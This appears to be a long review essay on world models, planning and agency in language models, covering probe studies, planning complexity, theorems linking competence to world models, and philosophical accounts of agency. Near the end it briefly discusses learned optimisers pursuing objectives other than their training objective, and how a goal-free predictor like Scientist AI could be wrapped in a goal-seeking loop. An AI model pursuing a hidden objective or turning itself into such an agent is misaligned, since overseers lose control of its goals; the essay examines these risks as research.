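*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a simpler kind of planning. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line ending in "habit", and inserting "green" instead made it write a line that led up to "green". The model had therefore chosen a final word several words ahead and used it to choose the words in between. This is planning in a limited sense, because almost any sentence can be steered towards a given word, whereas a Blocksworld plan fails if a single action is illegal.

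### The belief–action gap

The evidence is less clear for a language model acting in a small world. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning-trained model from OpenAI, in a 9×9 grid with 39 open squares. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, the prompt showed the whole grid as text and stated whether the agent held the key, but it left out earlier moves. The model reasoned in writing and then chose left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 200 trajectories with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, the researchers also had the model choose without reasoning.

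Probes read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together they gave a probability for every possible state s, which Okcu and colleagues treat as the model's belief. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the model's preferences from its choices, giving each state a value g(s) such that the model tended to move to states with higher values.

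Let Q(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from s, and let E stand for an average over the belief. If the model chooses a, its expected regret is

Δ = E[maxₐ′ Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)],

which is how far the chosen action falls short of the best action for each state, on average. The regret splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

R = maxₐ′ E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)],

I = E[maxₐ′ Q(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[Q(s, a′)].

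R is the belief–action gap, the value the model loses by not choosing the best action given its belief. I is the value of perfect information, the amount the model could gain by learning the true state before choosing. I depends on the belief and the values but not on the action the model took.

Suppose the belief gives a 70% chance that the agent is directly below the key and a 30% chance that the agent is directly to the left of the key. Reaching the key is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0.

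| Action | Value if below the key (70%) | Value if left of the key (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 3 |

If the agent moves right, R = 7 − 3 = 4. An agent that knew its position would always get 10, so I = 10 − 7 = 3, and the total regret is 7. If the agent moves up, R is 0 and the remaining regret of 3 comes entirely from uncertainty.

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities before and after reasoning. The table also gives the entropy of the belief, which is 0 when the belief is certain and grows as the belief spreads over more states. The last two columns cover only the 762 decisions in states the probes were not trained on.

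| Average | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the model's choices were more consistent with its decoded belief, although that belief was less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that a sharper estimate of the state does not by itself explain the improvement.

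But R can fall without any change in what the agent does. If the belief in the example flattens to 50–50, both actions have an expected value of 5. If the agent still moves right, R = 0, I = 5 and Δ = 5, compared with 4, 3 and 7 before. In the study's results, too, R falls, I rises and the total falls by less than R does. A vaguer belief tends to make the options look more alike, so any choice looks more reasonable.

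The decoded belief may have become vaguer only because of which tokens the probes read. In new states, the probes recovered the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The second set of probes read the last three tokens of the chain of thought, when the model was about to name a move and, with the grid still in the prompt, may no longer have needed its position there. Some of the fall in R may therefore reflect less accurate probes rather than better choices.

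The inferred preferences are also unreliable. The values fitted before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the model's choices in new states, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The values fitted after reasoning predicted 45.2%. If the fitted values describe the model's preferences badly, R can be large even when the model acts on its actual preferences. The method also can't distinguish a preference from a planning mistake. If the model moved towards a dead end because it wrongly predicted that the dead end led to the goal, the fitted values would show a preference for the dead end.

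In three decisions, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. These are the study's most direct examples of unused knowledge, but they are few, and the question may have made the model check the grid again. In a different grid with four rooms, values fitted from the model's activations to the best moves predicted those moves 96% of the time. Values fitted from the same activations to the model's own moves predicted them only 45% of the time. The activations therefore predicted the best moves better than the model's actual ones, but as with any probe, the fitting may have supplied some of the knowledge of the map.

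### Changes of mind during reasoning

To see when the model chose each move, Okcu and colleagues stopped it at up to 80 points in its reasoning and forced it to answer. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average and typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions with a clear announcement, the model typically settled on its move 523 tokens before announcing it.

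For 46 decisions, the researchers also asked the model at each point whether the agent had the key, whether the door was open, and which of the four neighbouring squares were walls. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

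We should expect this if the model was working out a route, because it can discover that a corridor is a dead end without learning anything new about the squares next to it. It often knew the present state well enough, and its mistakes were in planning later moves. But the six questions don't show whether it misjudged where a sequence of moves would lead or failed to consider a better sequence, because either mistake would leave its answers about the present state unchanged.

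### Edits to text and activations

The written reasoning strongly affected the choice. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and added the start of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the move that matched the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, while the move that matched the grid in the prompt averaged 0.13 to 0.17.

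The researchers inserted a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. When the move the model would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, it always switched to its second choice. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time.

Edits to the activations had much less effect. These edits covered up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations of those tokens with ones from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

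The contrast is less surprising given how the two sets of edits differed. Okcu and colleagues chose this place in the network because they could read from it how decided the model was, which is different from which move it favoured. Their edits also left in place the rest of a chain of thought that was typically about 1,500 tokens long. Bush and colleagues edited the plan itself and repeated the edit at every step. Okcu and colleagues say that their failed edits don't show that the model ignores the information, and that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of any failure.

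### Knowing and doing in a bandit task

Gemma 2 27B, an earlier model without reasoning training, often worked out the right action in writing but didn't take it, which is surprising if written reasoning has such a strong influence. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested the model on a bandit task, in which a player has 50 presses to share among several buttons. Each button gives random rewards around its own unknown average. To do well, the player must try unfamiliar buttons as well as return to good ones.

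A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks with each press of that button. It then presses the button with the highest score. An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button once before repeating any.

The prompt told Gemma to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Schmied and colleagues counted the written reasoning as correct if its highest score belonged to the right button. They called an action optimal if it was the one UCB would take, and greedy if it was only the best of the buttons already tried. The version of the study published in 2026 gives these shares of all decisions:

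| Written reasoning | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The figures in the table's first row, which covers correct reasoning, add up to 90%, but the text of the 2025 version gives this share as 87% in one place and 89% in another. Going by the table, when Gemma's reasoning was correct, it took the optimal action only 24% of the time and a greedy one 64% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

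By these definitions, an action was greedy only when Gemma pressed a button it had already tried while an untried one had the highest score. If the button with the highest score was one it had already tried, pressing it counted as optimal. A button stayed untried until Gemma pressed it, so a single omission could count against Gemma at every remaining step. The gap is real, but it mostly reflects limited exploration and doesn't show that Gemma generally failed to act on what it knew. When the researchers made Gemma try every button first, it came close to UCB's performance.

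Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the smaller 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions on their own written reasoning, with rewards from the game. Both chose better afterwards, and in games with ten buttons, the share of buttons the 2-billion version tried rose by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers say in the abstract that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence in the 2025 version of the paper is indirect, because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and the results for the trained models concern exploration and rewards.

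They also trained the 2-billion version to play noughts and crosses, where each move changes the board. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against a random opponent, training raised its average score from 0.15 to 0.75 when the prompt listed the legal moves. Without that list, the trained model reached only 0.45. Much of its remaining difficulty was therefore in recognising legal moves.

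## What theorems say about the link

A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, not only those that researchers have tested or probed. Some theorems concern how much work an agent with a perfect action model must still do to find a plan. Others concern whether an agent that reliably reaches its goals must have a world model.

### From a model to a plan

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even when nothing happens by chance and the planner knows the start state and every rule. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve, given unlimited time, with a moderate amount of memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Helmert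 and Röger (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, conclude that no program can solve every planning task in a moderate amount of time, defined the same way, unless P = PSPACE, which would mean that moderate time is enough for every problem in PSPACE. Few computer scientists believe that P = PSPACE, but nobody has disproved it.

A program can check whether a plan of at most N actions leads from state S₁ to state S₂ without using much memory. It tries every state S₃ as a halfway point and checks each half the same way. Each halving adds about one state to what the program has to store, so for plans of up to a billion actions it stores only about 30 states at a time, though it may run for an extremely long time. Bylander showed that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE by turning an arbitrary computation into a planning task. Facts record the contents of the computer's memory,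 a few actions carry out each step of the program, and the goal is for the program to accept its input. A fast general planner could therefore be used to solve every other problem in the class quickly.

Some tasks are hard because their plans are extremely long. With n true-or-false facts there are up to 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions. For example, suppose an agent must turn on all the switches in a row of 30, which all start off. It may turn on a switch only if every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off again. This task takes two sentences to describe, but completing it takes 1,073,741,823 actions. It requires no search, because at most one action is available at each step.

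Other tasks have short plans that are hard to find. If actions can only make facts true, a plan never needs more actions than there are facts. Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan exists is still NP-complete if some actions require a fact to be false, because one useful action can then block another. NP-complete problems are probably easier than PSPACE-complete ones, but no known method solves all of them quickly.

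Prediction is much easier than planning, since it takes only one state update per action. An agent with a perfect action model and flawless state tracking will therefore still fail at some planning tasks if its computing time is limited and P ≠ PSPACE. This would be another dissociation that arises only because planning is harder. The limit applies to classical planners as much as to language models, so it can't explain why one does better than the other.

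Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. If the limit is one of each, planning is still NP-hard, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody knows whether it is harder than that. Planning becomes easy if actions only require facts to be true and never make any false, as in the simplified tasks that many classical planners use for their estimates.

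### Finding any plan and finding the shortest

For planning in general, finding any plan and finding the shortest one are both PSPACE-complete. In Blocksworld, finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but finding any plan requires no search. The usual method, which starts by putting every block on the table, takes at most four actions per block, so the largest task in Corrêa and colleagues' test set, with 477 blocks, has a plan of at most 1,908 actions.

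*New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* describes the same pattern in many domains from planning competitions. A program can quickly decide whether a plan exists, but deciding whether one exists within a given length is NP-complete. Each proof that a domain is easy also gives a method for solving it. Bylander's theorem does not rule out that a language model that had learned such methods could do very well on these benchmarks with little search.

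The theorem also doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed at PlanBench. Complexity results describe how the required computation grows with the size of the task, and PlanBench's five-block tasks are small enough for a program to check every state almost instantly. GPT-4 also did about equally well whether it had to find any plan or an optimal one, so the distinction hardly mattered at that size.

### From reaching goals to a model

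*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether an agent could become generally capable without learning how its world works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it could, because an agent can observe the world directly instead of consulting a model of it.

The main theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes. The agent follows a fixed policy, which chooses one action based on the history so far and a goal.

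A goal consists of one or more sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen at some point or being in the hall at the next step. It may also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer, and it succeeds if it does one of them. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is:

- **Goal depth n** is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence.
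- **Failure rate δ** limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance that any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Theorem 1 states that for any n > 1, an observer who can see what the agent would choose for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

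|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error at depth 2 is at most √(0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.75. This bound is useless, because any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true value. At depth 51, the error is at most √(0.5 / 45) ≈ 0.11. The table gives the bound at other depths, and for an agent that achieves as little as a tenth of the best possible success rate.

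| Goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | no useful limit |
| 11 | 0.24 | no useful limit |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Even an agent that usually fails must reveal an accurate model if it meets this standard for deep enough goals.

### How either-or goals reveal probabilities

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two alternatives. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes lights a lamp, and we want to know the probability p that it does. We give the robot this goal: either wave, press the button ten times and light the lamp at most k times, or bow, press it ten times and light the lamp more than k times. The robot's first action tells us which alternative it has chosen. If p is 0.3, the alternatives have these chances of success:

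| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Bow |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Bow |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Wave |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Wave |

As k increases, a perfect robot switches from bowing to waving at k = 3, so we estimate that p is about 3/10. A robot with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because the wrong choice at k = 2 or k = 3 would reduce its chance of success by more than a tenth. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so our estimate would be rougher. The goal has depth 21, because each of the ten attempts has two sub-goals and the opening gesture adds one.

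When an outcome is certain or impossible, P(1 − P) is zero and the estimate is exact. An agent with any δ below 1 can never choose an impossible alternative over a possible one. If a Blocksworld agent met the theorem's assumptions, its choices would therefore reveal the complete action model.

### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Theorem 2 covers agents whose goals must be met by the next state. An observer cannot bound any individual transition probability from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose one button lights a lamp 90% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. An agent that wants the lamp lit in the next state presses the first button, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 51% and 50%. The observer can infer only that the first button is at least as likely to work as the second. Longer goals allow the observer to infer more,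 because a given series of successes and failures has a different probability if a button works 51% of the time than if it works 90% of the time.

### Tests of the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned a model from 500 to 10,000 random steps and used it to plan. The procedure used only the agents' choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no useful guarantee. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of about 0.03 from the agents with the most experience.

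This suggests that a few complete failures do little harm in simple worlds. But these agents were built with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover an existing model. It is not evidence that agents built without a world model develop one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to both cases. If the agent can act randomly, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser. In the earlier example with P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 51, the largest error it allows rises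 from about 0.11 to about 0.19.

The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can move at random and do as well as any other agent, perhaps without ever knowing that it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and may fail if slow success counts for less.

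Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the lamp example, the original proof requires a goal that lists all 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. The new proof compares one run of successes with one run of failures. If p is 0.3, a perfect robot prefers trying for three failures in a row (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) to trying for one success, but prefers trying for one success to trying for four failures in a row (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). These two choices show that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

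### A policy that determines a model

Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can learn to handle a wide range of long tasks without learning a world model. They add that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would also determine the transition probabilities without predicting anything. No real agent could store such a table, because the number of goals grows extremely fast with depth. A compact world model is a plausible alternative, but that is an argument about efficiency, which the theorem doesn't cover.

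The goals used in the proof also require very little planning. Cifuentes observes that they depend on telling which event is more likely, not on moving intelligently around the world. The theorem therefore assumes largely competence at prediction, and would not apply to an agent that was excellent at finding routes but bad at comparing such odds.

The theorem also does not rule out an agent that has an accurate world model but plans poorly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply.

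### Planning benchmarks and the theorem's assumptions

A plan can be long even when its goal has a depth of only 1. In Blocksworld, the goal is to eventually reach one of a set of states, which counts as a single sub-goal whether the plan takes 6 actions or 600. Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Theorem 2 covers only goals that must be met in the next state, so neither usefully covers most planning benchmarks.

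In Blocksworld, an agent that follows the usual recipe of first putting every block on the table can reach every possible goal. It never stacks one block on another while an old tower is still standing, so its choices would be the same whatever that action did. The theorem is consistent with Emami and colleagues' finding that models can plan almost perfectly on familiar tasks yet rank the legal actions poorly.

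The assumption about success is also stricter than it looks, because in a world without chance, an agent with a fixed policy either reaches a goal from a given start or doesn't. A failure rate below 1 therefore means that it must reach every achievable goal it faces. OpenAI's o1-preview missed 13 of 600 plain Blocksworld tasks, which would be enough to violate this assumption. However, experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest that a few failures may matter little in practice. Sokoban and Spanner also violate the requirement that the agent can get from any state to any other, because some actions in these domains can't be undone.

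Finally, most benchmarks give the model the rules in the prompt, so they test the policy of the network and the prompt together. Even if a language model met every assumption, the theorem would not show that it had learned the action model in training, because the observer might only be recovering the rules from the prompt.

### Models that capture only what matters

An agent with a narrow range of goals can plan well with a much less accurate model. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, makes this precise for agents that seek rewards. The value v(s) of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The Bellman update calculates it from the values of the possible next states:

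(Tv)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

Here π is the policy, r is the immediate reward, p gives the transition probabilities, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions v if they produce the same update for every combination of policy and function.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, so its expected value is 5. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, gives the same expected value. Its prediction is wrong every time, but an agent that compares actions by their expected value makes the same choice as it would with a correct model.

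Grimm argues that agents with limited capacity should learn models of this kind, because such models can be simpler without making the agent perform worse. He sees the same principle behind several successful systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that conventional methods ignore how the agent will use the model, so they may waste effort modelling irrelevant parts of the environment.

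A good planner could therefore do badly on a prediction test without being a counterexample to the view that planning requires a world model. A fairer test would cover only the consequences the planner needs to know to choose between its options.

The more varied an agent's goals are, the less its model can leave out. If a new goal makes the third state in the example worthless but doesn't change the other values, the expected value is still 5, but the model now predicts 0. Suppose the functions include the constant 0 and, for each state, a function that is 1 in that state and 0 in all others. Suppose also that the policies together try every action in every state. Then a model can match all the updates only if all its transition probabilities are correct.

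## Consequences for dividing agency into parts

Two people can agree about everything GPT-5 does and still disagree about whether it is an agent. One may use "agent" to mean something that can work out how to reach a goal, while the other means something that has goals of its own. Philosophers often deal with an ambiguous word like this by splitting it into more precise concepts and stating how those concepts are connected.

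### Credence and chance

Probability is the model case. If someone puts the probability of heads at 50%, they may be describing how confident they are, or they may be describing the coin, which would have the same tendency if nobody had ever thought about it. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), called the degree of confidence credence and the coin's tendency chance. He connected them with what he named the Principal Principle:

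C(A | X ∧ E) = x.

Here C stands for a reasonable person's initial credences, A is an event such as heads on tomorrow's toss, X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E is any other admissible evidence. Someone who knows that the chance of heads is 0.5 should be 50% confident of heads, even if the coin has landed heads in eight of the last ten tosses. Evidence is inadmissible if it reveals the result other than through its chance, as a reliable message from the future would.

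The principle connects the two concepts but keeps them distinct, since people can be confident of heads while knowing nothing about the coin. It applies only when a person's evidence is admissible. It is a claim about reasonable people, so a gambler who unreasonably ignores known odds does not refute it. Lewis amended the formula in 1994 because it conflicted with his own theory of what chances are.

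### World-modelling, planning and goals

Agency can be split into world-modelling, planning and goals. Richens and colleagues observe that three lines of research each work out one of a world model, a goal and a policy from the other two. Planning research derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, and their own theorem recovers the world model from a policy and its goals. For example, if we know that a robot wants to reach the kitchen and always takes the shortest route, we can infer from a detour that a door is locked. If we know which doors are locked, we can infer from its route where it is going. Both inferences assume that the robot is competent, which means assuming a link between the parts before measuring any of them.

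Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), divides agency into five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), use three: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (its preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (its knowledge together with its ability to reason). On this second account, a fully paralysed person may have high intelligence and strong preferences but no affordances.

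Accounts that divide agency into parts rate a system on each part instead of classing it as an agent or not. They don't settle which combinations of ratings are possible, such as whether a system could score high on planning and low on knowledge. Settling that requires principles that link the parts, and the studies of language models bear on three candidates.

### Competence requires a model

*If a system comes close to the best possible success rate on every goal in a wide range, including goals with several steps, then its choices determine an accurate model of what each action does.*

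Richens and colleagues prove a version of the claim that planning well requires an accurate world model. The main evidence against the claim is the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on the shortest paths between taxi stops, which found shortest routes even though its map was very poor. Grimm's work on value equivalence also explains how an agent with few goals can do without an accurate model.

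The principle would survive if we restricted it to competence across a wide enough range of goals and conditions. The taxi network usually failed after a single forced turn, so its competence was too narrow to count against the restricted principle. But we have to choose the range in advance. If we call a range wide only after finding that every system that masters it has a model, the principle becomes true by definition and no experiment can test it.

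An agent that can achieve a wide range of goals could still be badly wrong about rare events, such as unusual accidents. With a goal depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem allows an error of about 0.007 for an outcome whose probability is 0.001, nearly seven times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents need not learn some rare transitions.

### A model and search give competence

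*If a system correctly predicts what every action does, and searches systematically for long enough, it will find a plan whenever one exists.*

For a complete planner such as Fast Downward, this is a provable guarantee. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, Fast Downward solved nearly every task using rules that GPT-4 had written and people had corrected. But as Bylander's result shows, "long enough" may be impractically long. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go, whose nine rules fit on one page of code, although computing the best move is infeasible. The principle is useful only for tasks that the available computation can handle.

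Planning by search also requires a correct model, and even a small error rate can make most of the plans it finds fail. Suppose one plan in 10,000 works, and a model correctly classifies every working plan but misclassifies 1% of the others as working. A search that takes the first plan classified as working will pick one that works only about 1% of the time, because misclassified plans outnumber working ones by about 100 to 1. Bengio and colleagues call such finds "false treasures", which exist only in the model. More search doesn't help unless the planner can test its plans against the world.

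A system that has a model and can search may still fail to combine them. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, access to a perfect simulator lowered the success of six of nine agents. Wang and colleagues showed that a network can learn every edge of a graph without learning to chain two of them together, and that reinforcement learning can teach it to do so. The principle therefore holds for a planner whose designer has joined the parts, but a network may first need training that joins them.

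### An agent acts on its model

*Among the actions open to it, an agent takes the one with the best expected result, given its own world model and goals.*

Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent supports the principle that an agent acts on its beliefs and plans, because it usually followed a different route after they rewrote its internal plan. Gemma 2 is evidence against the principle, because Schmied and colleagues found that it often worked out the right button but pressed another. Okcu and colleagues' belief–action gap measures how far a model departs from this principle, and it was above zero both before and after reasoning.

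However, Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's goals from its choices, so their method assumes that the principle is roughly true and measures the exceptions. A full test would need separate evidence of the model's goals, which is hard to get because a model can state a goal without pursuing it.

The principle can also be read as a standard, like Lewis's. On this reading, an agent ought to act on its model, and Gemma 2 was irrational not to. This protects the principle from counterexamples but stops it from predicting what a given language model will do. To keep the principle as a prediction, we would have to restrict it to agents trained on the results of their own actions, and to information that reaches the point where they choose. Schmied and colleagues' smaller models chose better after such training, although nobody has shown that their knowing-doing gap closed.

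### The case for separate components

The best argument for treating a world model and a search procedure as separate is that engineers can build agents by combining them. They can replace the search without changing the model, use one model for many goals, and check the model's predictions without giving the system a goal. The parts can also differ greatly in size. In Go, for example, the rules are short but the networks that play it well are large.

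In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue that language models need an explicit world model because training on text rewards likely sequences but doesn't force a model's internal picture to change correctly when someone acts. They turned the written rules of a new game, FLUX, into a simulator and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning. These agents won about 79% of games, compared with 11% for language models working from text. The comparison can't isolate the value of a world model, because the winning agents had also practised the game and received its state in a convenient form.

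A working design of this kind doesn't show that a network trained as a whole develops the same division. Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network is better evidence of such a division, because the network still made legal turns without its goal compass. Bengio and colleagues, who favour separate models, concede that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn its model than in games where the rules are known.

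### The case for one graded capacity

On the opposing view, predicting one step and planning twenty steps ahead are the same skill at different levels of difficulty. A network first learns what usually follows an action, then learns to follow longer sequences, and finally learns to compare them. A network tested halfway through this process will seem to have a world model but no planner.

Several results fit this view well. GPT-4 was about as bad at following a given plan as at writing one. In Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment, training a model to predict boards helped it choose orders later. In Wang and colleagues' small Blocksworld, learning to reach goals improved a network's knowledge of the legal moves. The view also explains why reasoning training improves both tracking and planning, without assuming that the training adds a new part.

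The taxi network's compass is harder to explain if world knowledge and planning are a single skill, because the network should not then lose only its sense of direction. Supporters of the single-skill view could reply that a general skill may contain specialised mechanisms, as reading does, but this concedes much of the opposing view. Stages of training are also compatible with separate parts, since one stage could build the world model and the next the search. To decide between the views, researchers could compare a language model before and after reasoning training on tasks where its predictions were equally accurate both times. A large gain in planning would then have to come from something other than better prediction.

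### Dennett and the view from outside

Daniel Dennett thought that we should look for beliefs and desires in a system's behaviour rather than in its internal divisions. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do: from its physics, from its design, and from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Few people could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, but many can by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this last way really does have beliefs and desires.

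This view suits cases in which different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. We call people agents without examining their brains, and we would still do so if we learned that some plan by search and others by following a recipe. Richens and colleagues likewise define an agent by how well it reaches goals, whatever its training or architecture. On Dennett's view, the claim that an agent acts on its model is mainly a rule of interpretation, so if Gemma 2 keeps pressing the wrong button, we should revise our account of what it believes or wants, or stop describing it in those terms.

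One objection is that a system's internal workings matter once circumstances change. The shortest-path taxi network seemed to have a map of Manhattan until someone forced it off its route. Dennett could answer that its response to a forced turn is also behaviour, and that we should have observed it before crediting the network with a map. That seems right in principle, but it helps little if we need to predict what a system will do before an unusual situation arises. Looking inside the system can then be useful even to someone who thinks agency is a matter of behaviour.

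### What counts as an optimiser

The same disagreement appears in definitions of an optimiser. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues require a system to search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They worried that a network trained on one objective might learn to search for something else and pursue it competently in new situations. In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), Alex Flint requires only that a system tends to reach a small set of target states from many starting points, even if disturbed on the way.

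A program that follows the Blocksworld recipe, and starts again whenever someone knocks over a tower, is an optimiser by Flint's definition but not by that of Hubinger and colleagues, which requires internal search. A robot that runs Fast Downward once and then carries out the plan without sensing its surroundings meets only the second definition, because it searches but can't recover from a disturbance. Reasoning-trained models are hard to classify by the second definition because much of their searching takes place in text that the network writes and then reads back. Whether this search is internal depends on whether the chain of thought counts as part of the system.

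### Scientist AI

In 2025, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design for powerful AI that understands the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, favouring short ones that fit well. A neural network called the inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer to a question by averaging over those theories. Scientists could use the system to choose informative experiments. It could also block another AI's proposed action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

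The Scientist AI design leaves out goals and restricts affordances, but it keeps intelligence, which Bengio and colleagues define to include the reasoning needed to plan. In their view, a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no preferences, while one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. They intend Scientist AI to resemble the accurate classifier.

A predictor can hardly predict people well without some ability to plan, because people plan. Suppose someone asks how likely an expert at Sussman's task is to finish within six actions after first picking up B. The answer is zero, since any plan that starts this way needs at least eight actions, and a predictor that works this out has solved part of the planning problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, accept that an honest predictor must model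 other agents' planning, but they distinguish this from choosing its answers in order to bring something about.

### Reasoning training and the proposal

The jump in planning from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is a reason not to treat weak planning as a safeguard. Further training can turn a knowledgeable model that plans badly into one that plans well, and sometimes adding a search program is enough, as Hao and colleagues found with LLaMA-33B. Scientist AI is meant to be safe because it has no goals, but a user can easily supply one through a simple program. The program could query the predictor for how likely each possible action is to achieve the goal, carry out the one most likely to succeed, feed back the result and repeat. The 2025 proposal acknowledges this route to misuse and calls for guardrails, security measures and regulation.

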